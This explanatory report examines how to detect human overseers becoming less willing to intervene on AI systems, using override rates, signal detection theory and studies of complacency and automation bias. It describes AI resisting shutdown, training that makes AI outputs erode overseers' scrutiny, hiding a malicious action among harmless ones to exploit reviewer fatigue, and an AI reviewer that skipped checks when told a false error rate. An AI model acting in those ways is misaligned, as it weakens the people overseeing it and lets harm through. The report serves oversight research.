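# How to detect whether people are becoming less willing to intervene on AI systems

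## What it means to be willing to intervene, and how that can fade

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists it among ten principles for managing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running code or sending money. An overseer is anyone whose role includes checking an AI system and stopping or correcting it. An intervention is any act by which an overseer blocks, changes, interrupts or shuts down what the AI is doing. Oversight protects people only as long as overseers intervene when they should, and there are reasons to suspect that they do so less readily after months of working with a system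 that is usually right.

Suppose a clerk supervises an AI agent that pays suppliers. The clerk sees each payment on a screen before it goes out and can press a button to stop it. The button works throughout, but the clerk presses it 40 times in January, 33 in February, 25 in March and only 5 in June, out of about 2,000 payments each month. The clerk's override rate, meaning the share of an AI's outputs or proposed actions that an overseer rejects or changes, has fallen from 2% to 0.25%. The agent may have improved, leaving less to stop. In that case the clerk's reliance is justified trust, meaning reliance that has grown in step with the AI's real reliability, and nothing is wrong. But if bad payments are as common in June as in January, the change lies with the clerk or the clerk's surroundings, and it could have any of several quite different causes.

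### Four conditions for an intervention

The clerk needs the power to act, which means that pressing the button has to stop the payment and keep it stopped. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) warns of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that malfunctions or a workplace where everyone ignores what the overseer does. If a manager has started releasing the stopped payments every evening, the clerk has a pseudo-option even if the button works.

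The clerk also has to notice the bad payment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks this into steps. The information that reveals the problem has to reach the overseer, who then has to pick it out and interpret it correctly. A software update that reduced the invoice details to a one-line summary would stop that information from reaching the clerk, even if the clerk worked exactly as before.

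Then the clerk has to judge that the problem matters. A clerk can see that an invoice is a duplicate but assume the supplier will refund it. Gaube and colleagues treat this judgment as part of interpretation, since overseers use what they see to estimate how likely and how severe a harm is. It deserves to be a separate step, because someone who notices faults but thinks they are harmless needs different help from someone who doesn't notice them.

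Willingness to intervene is how readily an overseer acts on a given amount of evidence that something is wrong. It corresponds to the criterion in signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise. The criterion is the threshold for acting, or how strong the evidence of a problem must be before the overseer intervenes. A clerk who stopped payments on a hunch in January but stops them only when certain of an error in June has raised the threshold, even if the clerk can still spot bad invoices just as well.

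People can become less willing to intervene for ordinary reasons. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an overseer who must file a report after every override and lets an output through for fear that the explanation will sound weak. Gaube and colleagues tie willingness to intervene to a person's tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility.

In an example from outside AI, many car assembly lines have a cord that any worker can pull to flag a defect and, if necessary, stop the line. Lean Blog (2007) quotes a comparison in which workers at a Toyota plant in Kentucky pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled it twice a week. The quoted explanation is a long history of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. The counts can't prove this, because they don't show how many defects each line produced or how many people worked on it,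 but it seems unlikely that the Ford plant had a thousand times fewer problems worth flagging.

These conditions overlap somewhat. Sterz and colleagues also list four, but they combine noticing and judging into one condition, "epistemic access", and add self-control. Their example of lost self-control is a person overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's attention would wander. They also discuss "learned carelessness", which sets in when nothing bad has happened for some time. They say it could be either a failure of self-control or a case of intentions that no longer fit the job. The clerk is similarly hard to classify. Looking takes effort, so a clerk who no longer feels like looking will notice less. By the definition above that is a loss of noticing, because the clerk never had the evidence, but its cause looks a lot like unwillingness.

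A loss in any of the four looks the same from outside. The entry in the payment log is "approved" whether the clerk never looked at the payment, misread it, thought it trivial, or believed it was wrong and let it through anyway. The entry is also the same if the clerk gave up stopping payments because the manager reversed every stop.

An investigator who knows which payments were really bad can work out two rates for the clerk. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the overseer rejects. One way to know that a payment is bad is to use a planted error, a known fault deliberately placed in front of an overseer to see whether it gets caught. But the catch rate, too, falls whichever condition has failed, and therefore doesn't show which remedy is needed. The remedies have little in common,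 so a clearer display, for example, won't help a clerk who is afraid of the paperwork.

### Where the worry comes from

The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes an irony as a solution that makes its problem larger. Bainbridge starts with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the machine for faults and taking over when it fails.

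People are badly suited to both jobs. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies which found that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Operators will not do this well either if the equipment has run acceptably for a long time. The traditional remedy is to make them keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled.

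Taking over is no easier than monitoring. Skills decay without use, so even an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be skilled at running the process by hand. Yet operators have to take over just when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator must also decide whether those decisions are acceptable, using judgment that the company thought inadequate. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task.

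Most of this concerns noticing and skill, and Bainbridge reports no measurements of anyone's willingness over time. In the one anecdote directly about willingness, managers at an automated plant had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. The managers, at least, thought these operators were too willing to intervene, and Bainbridge connects the episode with how much workers value their own skill. So whether willingness fades under automation depends on the people and on what the job gives them.

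Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, went on to examine the watching problem, and two of their terms recur in discussions of AI. Automation complacency is checking a machine less because it has usually been right. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey combined the research on both in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They read the experiments as showing that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Complacency therefore looks more like a way of rationing attention than like laziness. Sterz and colleagues call it rational to look elsewhere when a system performs reliably, though people then miss the occasional failure. Thirty years after Bainbridge's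 paper, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that rely on technology and found that the machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

Research on shutting down advanced AI began with a different concern, that the AI would resist. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, traces this research to a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues and restates the task as designing an AI that shuts down when people ask it to, does not try to prevent them from asking, and otherwise does its job competently. These requirements all apply to the AI, so it could meet every one of them and still keep running during a disaster because nobody asked it to stop.

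In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) argues that an AI allowing itself to be shut down is a safeguard only if humans judge well whether to shut it down and then act on that judgment. Conitzer thinks neither is guaranteed, since people may struggle to assess the AI and "may be tempted to continue reaping the benefits".

Conitzer proposes giving the AI the goal of being switched off and placing it in a deliberately weak enclosure with an off switch just outside. An AI that became dangerously capable would break out and switch itself off, with no human decision needed. But the proposal still depends on the operators being willing to leave the AI off. After such a shutdown, they might simply strengthen the enclosure and restart the AI, perhaps many times, which would make the failsafe pointless.

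### Habit, dependence and influence

Willingness to intervene could fade in at least three ways. The most familiar is habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that repeats many times, as when a family stops getting up for a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast. AI agents that ask permission before each step make habituation more likely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve one prompt after another just so the agent can carry on. The result is approval fatigue, in which a person who must approve many actions stops reading them.

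Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process, which they call "oversight saturation", in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. Repeated requests wear down scrutiny until review becomes a reflex. Reviewers may then disengage and, over time, lose the knowledge they need to review. They add that all of this can be happening long before any failure gets through. Bainbridge's operator faced the opposite condition, a screen on which almost nothing happened, but having too little to do can apparently lead to the same inattention as having too much to approve.

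A person or organisation is dependent on an AI when working without it has become difficult, expensive or impossible. Dependence can make people less willing to intervene even when they are paying full attention. A driver who has followed satellite navigation for years may suspect a wrong turning in a strange city but follow the directions anyway, because switching it off would mean being lost. In the accounts office, suppose the firm has let two of the clerk's colleagues go since January. The clerk has the button, sees the fault and thinks it serious, but stopping the agent for a day now means making that day's payments by hand with nobody to help. Gaube and colleagues list effort and economic cost among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible at all, so extreme dependence becomes a loss of the power to intervene. Conitzer imagines an extreme case in which people come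 to rely on a powerful AI, possibly for their existence, and one day it manages to switch itself off.

An AI can also make its overseer less willing to intervene through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when that makes its answers less accurate. Someone whose chatbot praises every business idea they show it may come to like and trust it, and then be slow to contradict it when it gets the accounts wrong.

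Mitchell and colleagues describe how training could make people less willing to intervene without anyone intending it. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signs of human approval, and a tired overseer approves whatever reads fluently. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which further weaken the next overseer's scrutiny. Their slogan for this is "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's studies and presents the loop as a possibility. If the loop does occur, it would be a problem for the shutdown researchers' rule that an AI should not try to prevent people from asking it to stop, because people would ask less often without the AI trying to prevent them.

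One route can easily lead to another. A clerk who has stopped reading the prompts will also lose practice at the work, which gives the clerk more reason to rely on the agent and believe its reassuring summaries.

### An afternoon, a year, a generation of staff

How long the decline takes matters as much as how it happens. Some of it occurs within a single session, as with Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance or the tiredness of someone approving the three-hundredth payment of the day. Rest should reverse most of this short-term decline, and an employer can address it with breaks and shorter shifts.

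One person's willingness to intervene can also decline over months, so that the clerk, even when rested, intervenes less on a Monday in June than on a Monday in January. Learned carelessness, fading skills and growing dependence all develop this slowly, so researchers can't observe them directly in an experiment that lasts an afternoon. If the clerk worked mornings in January and late shifts in June, and the records don't show this, ordinary tiredness would look like a lasting change.

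Willingness to intervene can fall across an organisation without any individual changing. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, skills that later generations could not be expected to have. Suppose ten overseers with equal workloads each stop 8 bad payments in 10. Every three months one of them leaves, and the replacement, who has never done the job without the agent, stops 4 in 10. After fifteen months half the staff are new and the office's catch rate is 60%. After thirty months it is 40%. A researcher who tracked each person would find no change in any of the twenty people's catch rates, and would report that nobody had become less willing to intervene.

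## What a falling override rate can and cannot show

A clerk's override rate depends both on how often the agent is wrong and on how the clerk responds. A short formula separates the two:

override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the AI's error rate, h is the catch rate and f is the false override rate. The product e × h is the share of all actions that are wrong and rejected, and (1 − e) × f is the share that are correct but rejected. This holds by definition for any overseer and any AI, provided that each action is either right or wrong.

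Suppose a clerk at a smaller firm reviews 1,000 payments a month. At the start, the agent gets 10% of them wrong, and the clerk catches 80% of the wrong payments and stops 2% of the correct ones. The clerk therefore stops 80 of the 100 wrong payments, misses the other 20, and stops 18 of the 900 correct ones, for a total of 98 overrides.

A year later, the number of overrides has roughly halved. The firm may have bought a better agent, which gets only 4% of payments wrong, while the clerk works as before. The clerk then stops 32 of the 40 wrong payments and 19 of the 960 correct ones, making 51 overrides and missing 8 errors. Alternatively, the agent may be no better and the clerk may have become less willing to act, catching only 50% of the wrong payments and stopping only 0.2% of the correct ones. The clerk then stops 50 wrong payments and about 2 correct ones, making 52 overrides and missing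 50 errors.

The override rate is not enough to tell these two situations apart, because the difference between 51 and 52 is smaller than ordinary monthly variation. Yet one firm sends out 8 bad payments a month and the other sends out 50. A falling override rate in radiology or code review could have either of the same two explanations.

The override rate can also stay steady while the clerk catches a smaller share of the agent's errors. If the agent's error rate doubled to 20% and the clerk's catch rate fell to 41%, the clerk would still make 98 overrides a month, but 118 bad payments would go out.

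The level of the override rate is as ambiguous as its trend. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a paper on AI advice to doctors, cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. High rates are usually taken to mean that the alerts are bad. A perfect overseer's override rate equals e, so a rate of 90% could mean that nine alerts in ten are useless. It could also mean that doctors dismiss the same share without reading them, in which case h and f are both 90%. The paper instead treats overrides as expert judgments from which an AI can learn, but that works only if the doctor actually weighed the alert.

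### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory can describe what changed in the clerk. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI. Suppose every payment gives the clerk some impression of how wrong it looks. The impressions from correct payments form a bell curve, and those from wrong payments form a second bell curve of the same width, shifted towards "looks wrong". The clerk picks a cut-off and stops every payment that looks worse than that.

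The distance between the two curves is the clerk's sensitivity, d′. The position of the cut-off is the threshold, c, measured from the midpoint between the curves. Both follow from the catch rate and the false override rate:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 2% becomes −2.05. A positive c means the clerk leans towards letting payments through.

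At the start, the clerk's sensitivity is 0.84 + 2.05, or about 2.9, and the threshold is about 0.6. If the firm buys a better agent and the clerk works as before, neither number changes. For the less willing clerk, z(h) is 0 and z(f) is −2.88, so sensitivity is still about 2.9 but the threshold has risen to about 1.4.

The rise in the clerk's threshold from 0.6 to 1.4 is easier to grasp as a probability. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) model a radiologist who reports a disease once its odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed case. If the clerk follows the same rule and knows that the agent's error rate is 10%, a threshold of 0.6 means stopping any payment that looks at least 39% likely to be wrong, and a threshold of 1.4 means waiting until it looks about 87% likely. Under this rule, the clerk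 has gone from treating a false override as somewhat less bad than a missed error to treating it as seven times as bad, perhaps because of the paperwork.

But a clerk who still acts at 39% and wrongly believes that the agent errs only once in a hundred payments would also have a threshold of 1.4. Reluctance and a mistaken belief therefore give the same values of h, f, d′ and c. An employer could start to tell them apart by asking clerks how often they think the agent is wrong.

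Another complication is that the clerk may stop looking at some of the payments. If the clerk reviews 53% of them as carefully as before and approves the rest unread, the catch rate and the false override rate both fall to 53% of what they were, which again gives 52 overrides.

| Situation | Wrong payments caught | Correct payments stopped | Overrides | Missed errors | Share of overrides that were right | d′ | c |
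|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 2% | 98 | 20 | 82% | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Better agent, same clerk | 80% | 2% | 51 | 8 | 63% | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Same agent, less willing clerk | 50% | 0.2% | 52 | 50 | 97% | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Same agent, clerk reads only 53% | 42% | 1.1% | 52 | 58 | 82% | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The clerk who reads only half the payments seems to have a lower sensitivity (d′) and a higher threshold (c), even though neither has changed for the payments the clerk reads. A rise in c is therefore weak evidence of unwillingness on its own, but better evidence if d′ holds steady.

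Real overseers can change their threshold while their accuracy stays the same. In an online experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others got recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who got recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. For those who got a plain recommendation or one with an explanation, the threshold also fell within minutes, between the ten training trials and the ten test trials. But this was the threshold for reporting a theme, whether or not the AI had found one, so the drop doesn't mean that people became more willing to contradict the AI.

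The threshold can also move while the catch rate hardly changes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models approve or reject restaurant recommendations, some with planted errors, and varied how elaborately the recommending AI described its own checking. The five models together rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations however long the description was. But in the most susceptible model, the false override rate rose from 58% to 96% as the descriptions grew more detailed. The catch rate alone would not have revealed this change. The overseers were AI models and their threshold moved towards rejecting more, so the experiment supports measuring both rates but provides no evidence about whether people become reluctant to intervene.

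### Data that would separate the explanations

The firm doesn't know whether each payment was correct, and ordinary records are a poor way to find out. Agarwal and colleagues mention the "selective labels" problem in observational studies of this kind, where the outcomes available for study depend on the decisions people made. If the clerk stops a payment, nobody learns whether the supplier would have complained, and if the clerk approves a wrong one, the mistake may never be discovered.

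The most useful remedy is to check a random sample of the payments the clerk approved. In a sample of 200, an auditor would expect to find about 4 errors at the start, about 2 after the firm bought a better agent, and about 11 if the clerk had become less willing to intervene. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an essay on measuring the time that AI saves, recommends auditing finished work blind. Here, that should mean the auditor doesn't know whether the clerk approved or stopped each payment. Planting known errors is another way to observe h directly.

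The auditor should also look at the payments that the clerk stopped. The less willing clerk and the clerk who reads half the payments miss about the same number of errors, but 97% of the less willing clerk's overrides are correct, compared with 82% of the other's. A manager who scores overseers by how often their overrides are correct would therefore give the less willing clerk the best score. The clerk working with a better agent would get the worst score, 63%, even though that clerk's behavior has not changed.

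The false override rate is hard to estimate precisely because the counts are small. The less willing clerk makes about two false overrides a month. In a month with none, z(f) would be infinite, so researchers have to replace the zero rate with a small positive number, commonly 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases. With 900 correct payments, a difference of two payments would then raise the clerk's threshold from 1.4 to 1.6. An employer would need to pool several months of audits before relying much on c.

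Two records that are easier to collect would help. A log of when the firm changed the agent would show whether overrides fell around the time of an update. A log of which invoices the clerk opened would show which payments the clerk approved without reading the invoice, though it wouldn't show whether the clerk read the invoices that were opened.

### A better AI can raise the threshold

So far we have assumed that the clerk's habits stay the same as the agent improves. This is unrealistic, because people miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* compared searches in which the target was present 50% of the time with searches in which it was present 10% of the time. Participants found 58% of the targets when they were common and 40% when they were rare. False alarms also fell, from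 2% to 0.4%. These averages give nearly the same sensitivity in both conditions (2.3 and 2.4), but a threshold that rose from about 0.9 to about 1.45 when targets were rare.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were about 1.8 standard deviations higher, but their sensitivity did not reliably differ. If the same thing happens to people overseeing AI, improving the agent will be enough to lower h and f. The clerk would look less willing to intervene, and the override rate would fall further than the drop in the agent's errors alone would explain.

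The effect may not carry over. Nearly all the searches were for targets such as shapes, weapons or tumours in images, and the comparison condition always had targets present about half the time. If an agent's error rate falls from 10% to 4%, the change is six percentage points. The gaps in these studies ranged from 25 to 48 points, and Caruso and colleagues found that larger gaps produced larger shifts. Smaller studies also reported more extreme effects, which can indicate that weaker results went unpublished.

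People's threshold for counting a case as the rare thing rose much more when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more borderline cases as the rare thing. An overseer who seldom hears how approved actions turned out might therefore come to count either more or fewer borderline actions as problems.

Some of this rise is sensible. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard result that the best threshold depends on how common the signal is, how sensitive the observer is and how bad each kind of mistake is. Gaube and colleagues likewise list prior beliefs and the perceived downsides of errors and interventions among the influences on an overseer's interpretation.

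Suppose the clerk with the better agent still stops every payment that looks at least 39% likely to be wrong. Wrong payments are now rarer, so it takes stronger evidence to reach 39%, and the threshold should rise from 0.6 to about 0.95. The catch rate then falls to 69%, and the clerk makes 36 overrides and misses 12 errors. The override rate and the catch rate have both dropped, but nothing has gone wrong. If the clerk's attitude to costs is unchanged, the less willing clerk's threshold of 1.4 would be right only if the agent's error rate had fallen to about 1%.

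### When it makes sense to check less

The same reasoning applies to how much effort people put into inspecting an AI system's work. A good record can justify less inspection, and so can an expected loss too small to be worth the effort.

Bayes' rule shows how much a good record should count. Suppose the clerk starts out thinking it equally likely that the agent gets 10% of payments wrong or 1%. The clerk then checks 30 payments thoroughly and finds them all correct. An agent with a 10% error rate would get all 30 right about 4% of the time, and an agent with a 1% error rate about 74% of the time. The clerk should now put the chance that the agent has the 10% error rate at about 5%, and should expect around 1.5% of future payments to be wrong, down from 5.5%.

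Whether that is low enough to stop checking depends on the costs. In Lijo's model, a worker reviewing an AI's draft takes 5 minutes on average to find a defect if one is there and 10 minutes to repair it. A defect that escapes costs somebody 600 minutes later. Checking then pays only if the draft's chance of containing a defect is above a break-even rate:

break-even error rate = time to find a defect ÷ (cost of an escaped defect − cost of repairing it)

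The break-even error rate here is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. Below that rate, the worker shouldn't check drafts at all. Above it, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, from about 8 minutes per draft when 4% of drafts are defective to about 12 minutes when 10% are.

As the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 4%, this ideal worker spends less time checking, so the worker's catch rate also falls, from about 92% to about 79%. The share of all drafts that go out with a defect stays at 0.85% throughout. A supervisor who treated every drop in the catch rate as a warning would therefore reprimand a worker who was checking optimally. A better measure would be the number of errors that get through per thousand actions, compared with the harm an error causes.

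The right amount of checking can also differ for the worker and the employer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result, with separate utilities for the worker and the institution. Checking takes effort, and finding an error takes more, since the worker then has to redo the task. If the employer pays for missed errors and the worker has to work overtime to fix the ones they catch, the worker may reasonably check less than the employer would want.

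Formal models differ on whether greater reliability justifies less monitoring. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often people in a flight simulation should look at an automated task while doing other tasks by hand. The best schedule was the same however reliable the automation was. So a supervisor can't assume that an overseer who looks less often at a more reliable machine is responding rationally. Whether they are depends on how much looking disrupts their other work and how much harm a missed failure would do in that job.

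### Where the argument for checking less breaks down

The argument is weakest when errors are rare and very harmful. In Lijo's example, a worker who wants to be 95% confident that the error rate is below break-even must check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the break-even rate. If an escaped defect wasted 100,000 minutes instead of 600, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.005% and the worker would need roughly 60,000 clean drafts. At 1,000 drafts a month, that would mean checking every draft for five years. Nearly every overseer who stops checking for disasters stops long before they have seen enough clean cases to justify it.

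A record is also evidence only about the system that produced it. When the developer replaces the model behind an agent, or the firm gives it a new kind of work, the 352 clean drafts no longer describe the current system. The new model may well be better overall, but it can fail where the old one was reliable. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should confirm an agent's steps, suggests estimating reliability from the agent's performance in actual use, since benchmark scores can be too optimistic. It also gives a reason to check occasionally even after errors have become rare, which is to keep the user's trust in line with the agent's performance.

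The most serious problem is a record that the overseer never verified. A payment that the clerk approves without reading looks clean whether it was right or wrong. If the clerk only skimmed the 30 payments and would have noticed one error in ten, finding nothing wrong is almost as likely with the bad agent as with the good one. The clerk's estimate of the chance that the agent is bad should then fall only from 50% to 43%. But a clerk who counts the 30 payments as 30 successes will lower it to 5%, check even less next month, and gather even weaker evidence, all while believing that they are learning from experience.

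Lijo tested the effect of a false record, using AI reviewers instead of people. A language model checked short financial briefs for wrong figures, under instructions that penalized both lookups and missed errors. 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the model was told this rate, it checked every brief to some extent and missed no errors. When it was falsely told the rate was 3%, it did no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It corrected every error whose evidence it looked up, so it missed only errors it hadn't checked. Adding a warning to treat claims about the record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the model's response described the 3% figure as unverified, but the model still checked nothing.

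A human clerk might be more suspicious, or might not follow the prices so literally. The 227 radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI's predictions less weight than Bayes' rule called for, even though those predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. They also treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own judgment, when both came partly from the same X-ray. People can therefore drift towards trusting an AI too little as well as too much.

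In Lijo's model, trusting the AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. A worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes a draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who believes it is ten times its true value loses only about 7 minutes. These figures hold when the true error rate is well above break-even.

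### When more review makes things worse

Giving overseers more to review could backfire, even when they miss errors because they look too little. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models why. In the model, software called a guard gives each action that a coding agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the rest to a human reviewer, so lowering the cut-off sends the reviewer more actions.

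Turan assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, the reviewer's capacity. Each further review lowers the chance of catching one by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%, and the formula doesn't account for rest. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but has a 50% chance of catching one at the 50th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

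A guard that escalates too few actions lets dangerous ones run unseen, while escalating too many leaves the reviewer exhausted by the time the dangerous ones arrive. In Turan's simulation of 125 actions, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 did best when the guard escalated 64% of them. At that rate, 42% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when the guard escalated everything. With a capacity of 50, the best escalation rate was 72%, and 22% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% under full escalation.

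An extra review may catch a dangerous action, but it also makes the reviewer less reliable on later ones. Suppose the reviewer is down to 80% reliability and still has ten dangerous actions to review before reaching the bottom. One more review now lowers the chance of catching each of them by 2 percentage points, a loss of 0.2 expected catches. At 80% reliability, the extra action must have at least a 25% chance of being dangerous to make up for that loss.

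An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% of routine actions blocked every attempt until there were about 100 harmless actions.

No human reviewers took part in this work. Turan chose the fatigue curve and says that the result follows from it. All the results use the same 125 actions, which Turan labelled alone and deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Two thirds of them count as dangerous, a far higher share than in an ordinary working day. Three language-model "personas" that labelled the same actions agreed only moderately with one another, and their majority verdict matched Turan's label 74% of the time. The model gives good reason to think that more review can reduce safety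 if reviewers tire quickly enough, but a real team shouldn't use the 64% and 72% figures to set its guard.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which escalating selected cases caught about 15% more true problems than reviewing everything, at the same false alarm rate. This fits the view that attention is limited, but it doesn't measure how a reviewer's reliability declines with each review.

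Escalation settings also affect the override rate directly, because e in the formula is the error rate among the actions that reach the overseer. Suppose the clerk's firm starts sending 2,000 payments a month for review instead of 1,000, and the extra 1,000 are all routine and correct. With the same agent and an equally careful clerk, overrides rise from 98 to 118, but the override rate falls from 9.8% to 5.9%. If the doubled workload also tires the clerk, the rate will fall further, and the firm won't be able to separate the two effects from the log unless it recorded which payments it began sending and when.

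## Laboratory experiments on complacency and deference to machines

The main difficulty with a company's records is that people may intervene less because the machine has improved. In a laboratory, experimenters can rule this out by keeping the machine's error rate fixed and measuring whether people miss more failures. Psychologists first used this method to study complacency in simulated cockpits. More recent experiments give doctors advice from an AI, some of it wrong.

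### Watching a steady machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at catching a machine's failures. In four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation, 40 participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. Participants also had to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

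After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. The constant routines included both good and poor ones, so steadiness seems to have mattered more than quality. If the same holds for AI agents, a clerk might watch an agent with a steady error rate less closely than one whose error rate varies, even if both make the same number of errors.

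When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. They could therefore recognise a failure when they looked for it, but in the full simulation they looked less because they were also steering and managing fuel. This was a failure to notice malfunctions, as nothing in the experiment gave participants a reason to keep quiet about one they had seen.

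Complacency is easy to confuse with the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over a long watch that worried Bainbridge. Researchers have observed this decline in people who look for network intrusions, operate semi-automated trains and control industrial processes. It can't explain the difference between the groups in the 1993 experiment, because both had worked for the same length of time when their performance diverged. The remedies also differ, since someone with a vigilance decrement needs a break and the complacent participants needed less competing work.

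Vigilance research also provides some of the oldest evidence about thresholds. In some tasks, people detect fewer signals as the watch goes on because they have lost sensitivity. In many others, they detect fewer mainly because their threshold has risen and they are less willing to report a signal, often because they have learned how rare signals are.

People are especially likely to miss or mishandle a reliable machine's first failure, a tendency human-factors researchers call the first-failure effect. After that failure, they trust the machine less and watch it more closely, at least for a while. Experimenters usually want to show each participant many failures so they can measure the catch rate precisely, but each failure warns the participant to watch for the next. The average catch rate over twelve failures will therefore probably be higher than the rate for the first. A clerk whose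 agent has made no visible mistake for six months is like a participant who has not yet seen a failure, and an experimenter can observe each person's response to a first failure only once.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and it affected teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions prevented it. Reminding everyone to stay alert or adding a second reviewer is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent missed errors.

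### Wrong advice about mammograms

Unlike the routine in the flight simulator, which acted by itself, most medical AI offers advice that a doctor can reject. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when that advice is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for breast findings and showed them a suggested category for each, which supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

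Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but less than 20% of the time on the 12 mammograms where it was wrong. The most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, did considerably better on those 12, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 45.5%. This comparison assumes that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others.

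Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, avoided this problem by having each reader judge the same mammograms twice. Ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, first read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial AI that marks suspicious regions and scores each out of 100, displaying only marks that score 10 or more. The full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

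The AI missed 14 of the cancers in the set. On these cases, readers had a median sensitivity of 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. Sensitivity here means the share of real cases that a reader finds, not d′.

Readers did better with the AI, however, on 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked as suspicious. They correctly cleared a median of 21% of these cases when working alone and 39% with the AI. Their catch rate with the AI was therefore 39% for both kinds of AI error, but this was a gain over working alone for the healthy cases and a large loss for the other kind. Testing readers only with the AI would not have revealed this difference.

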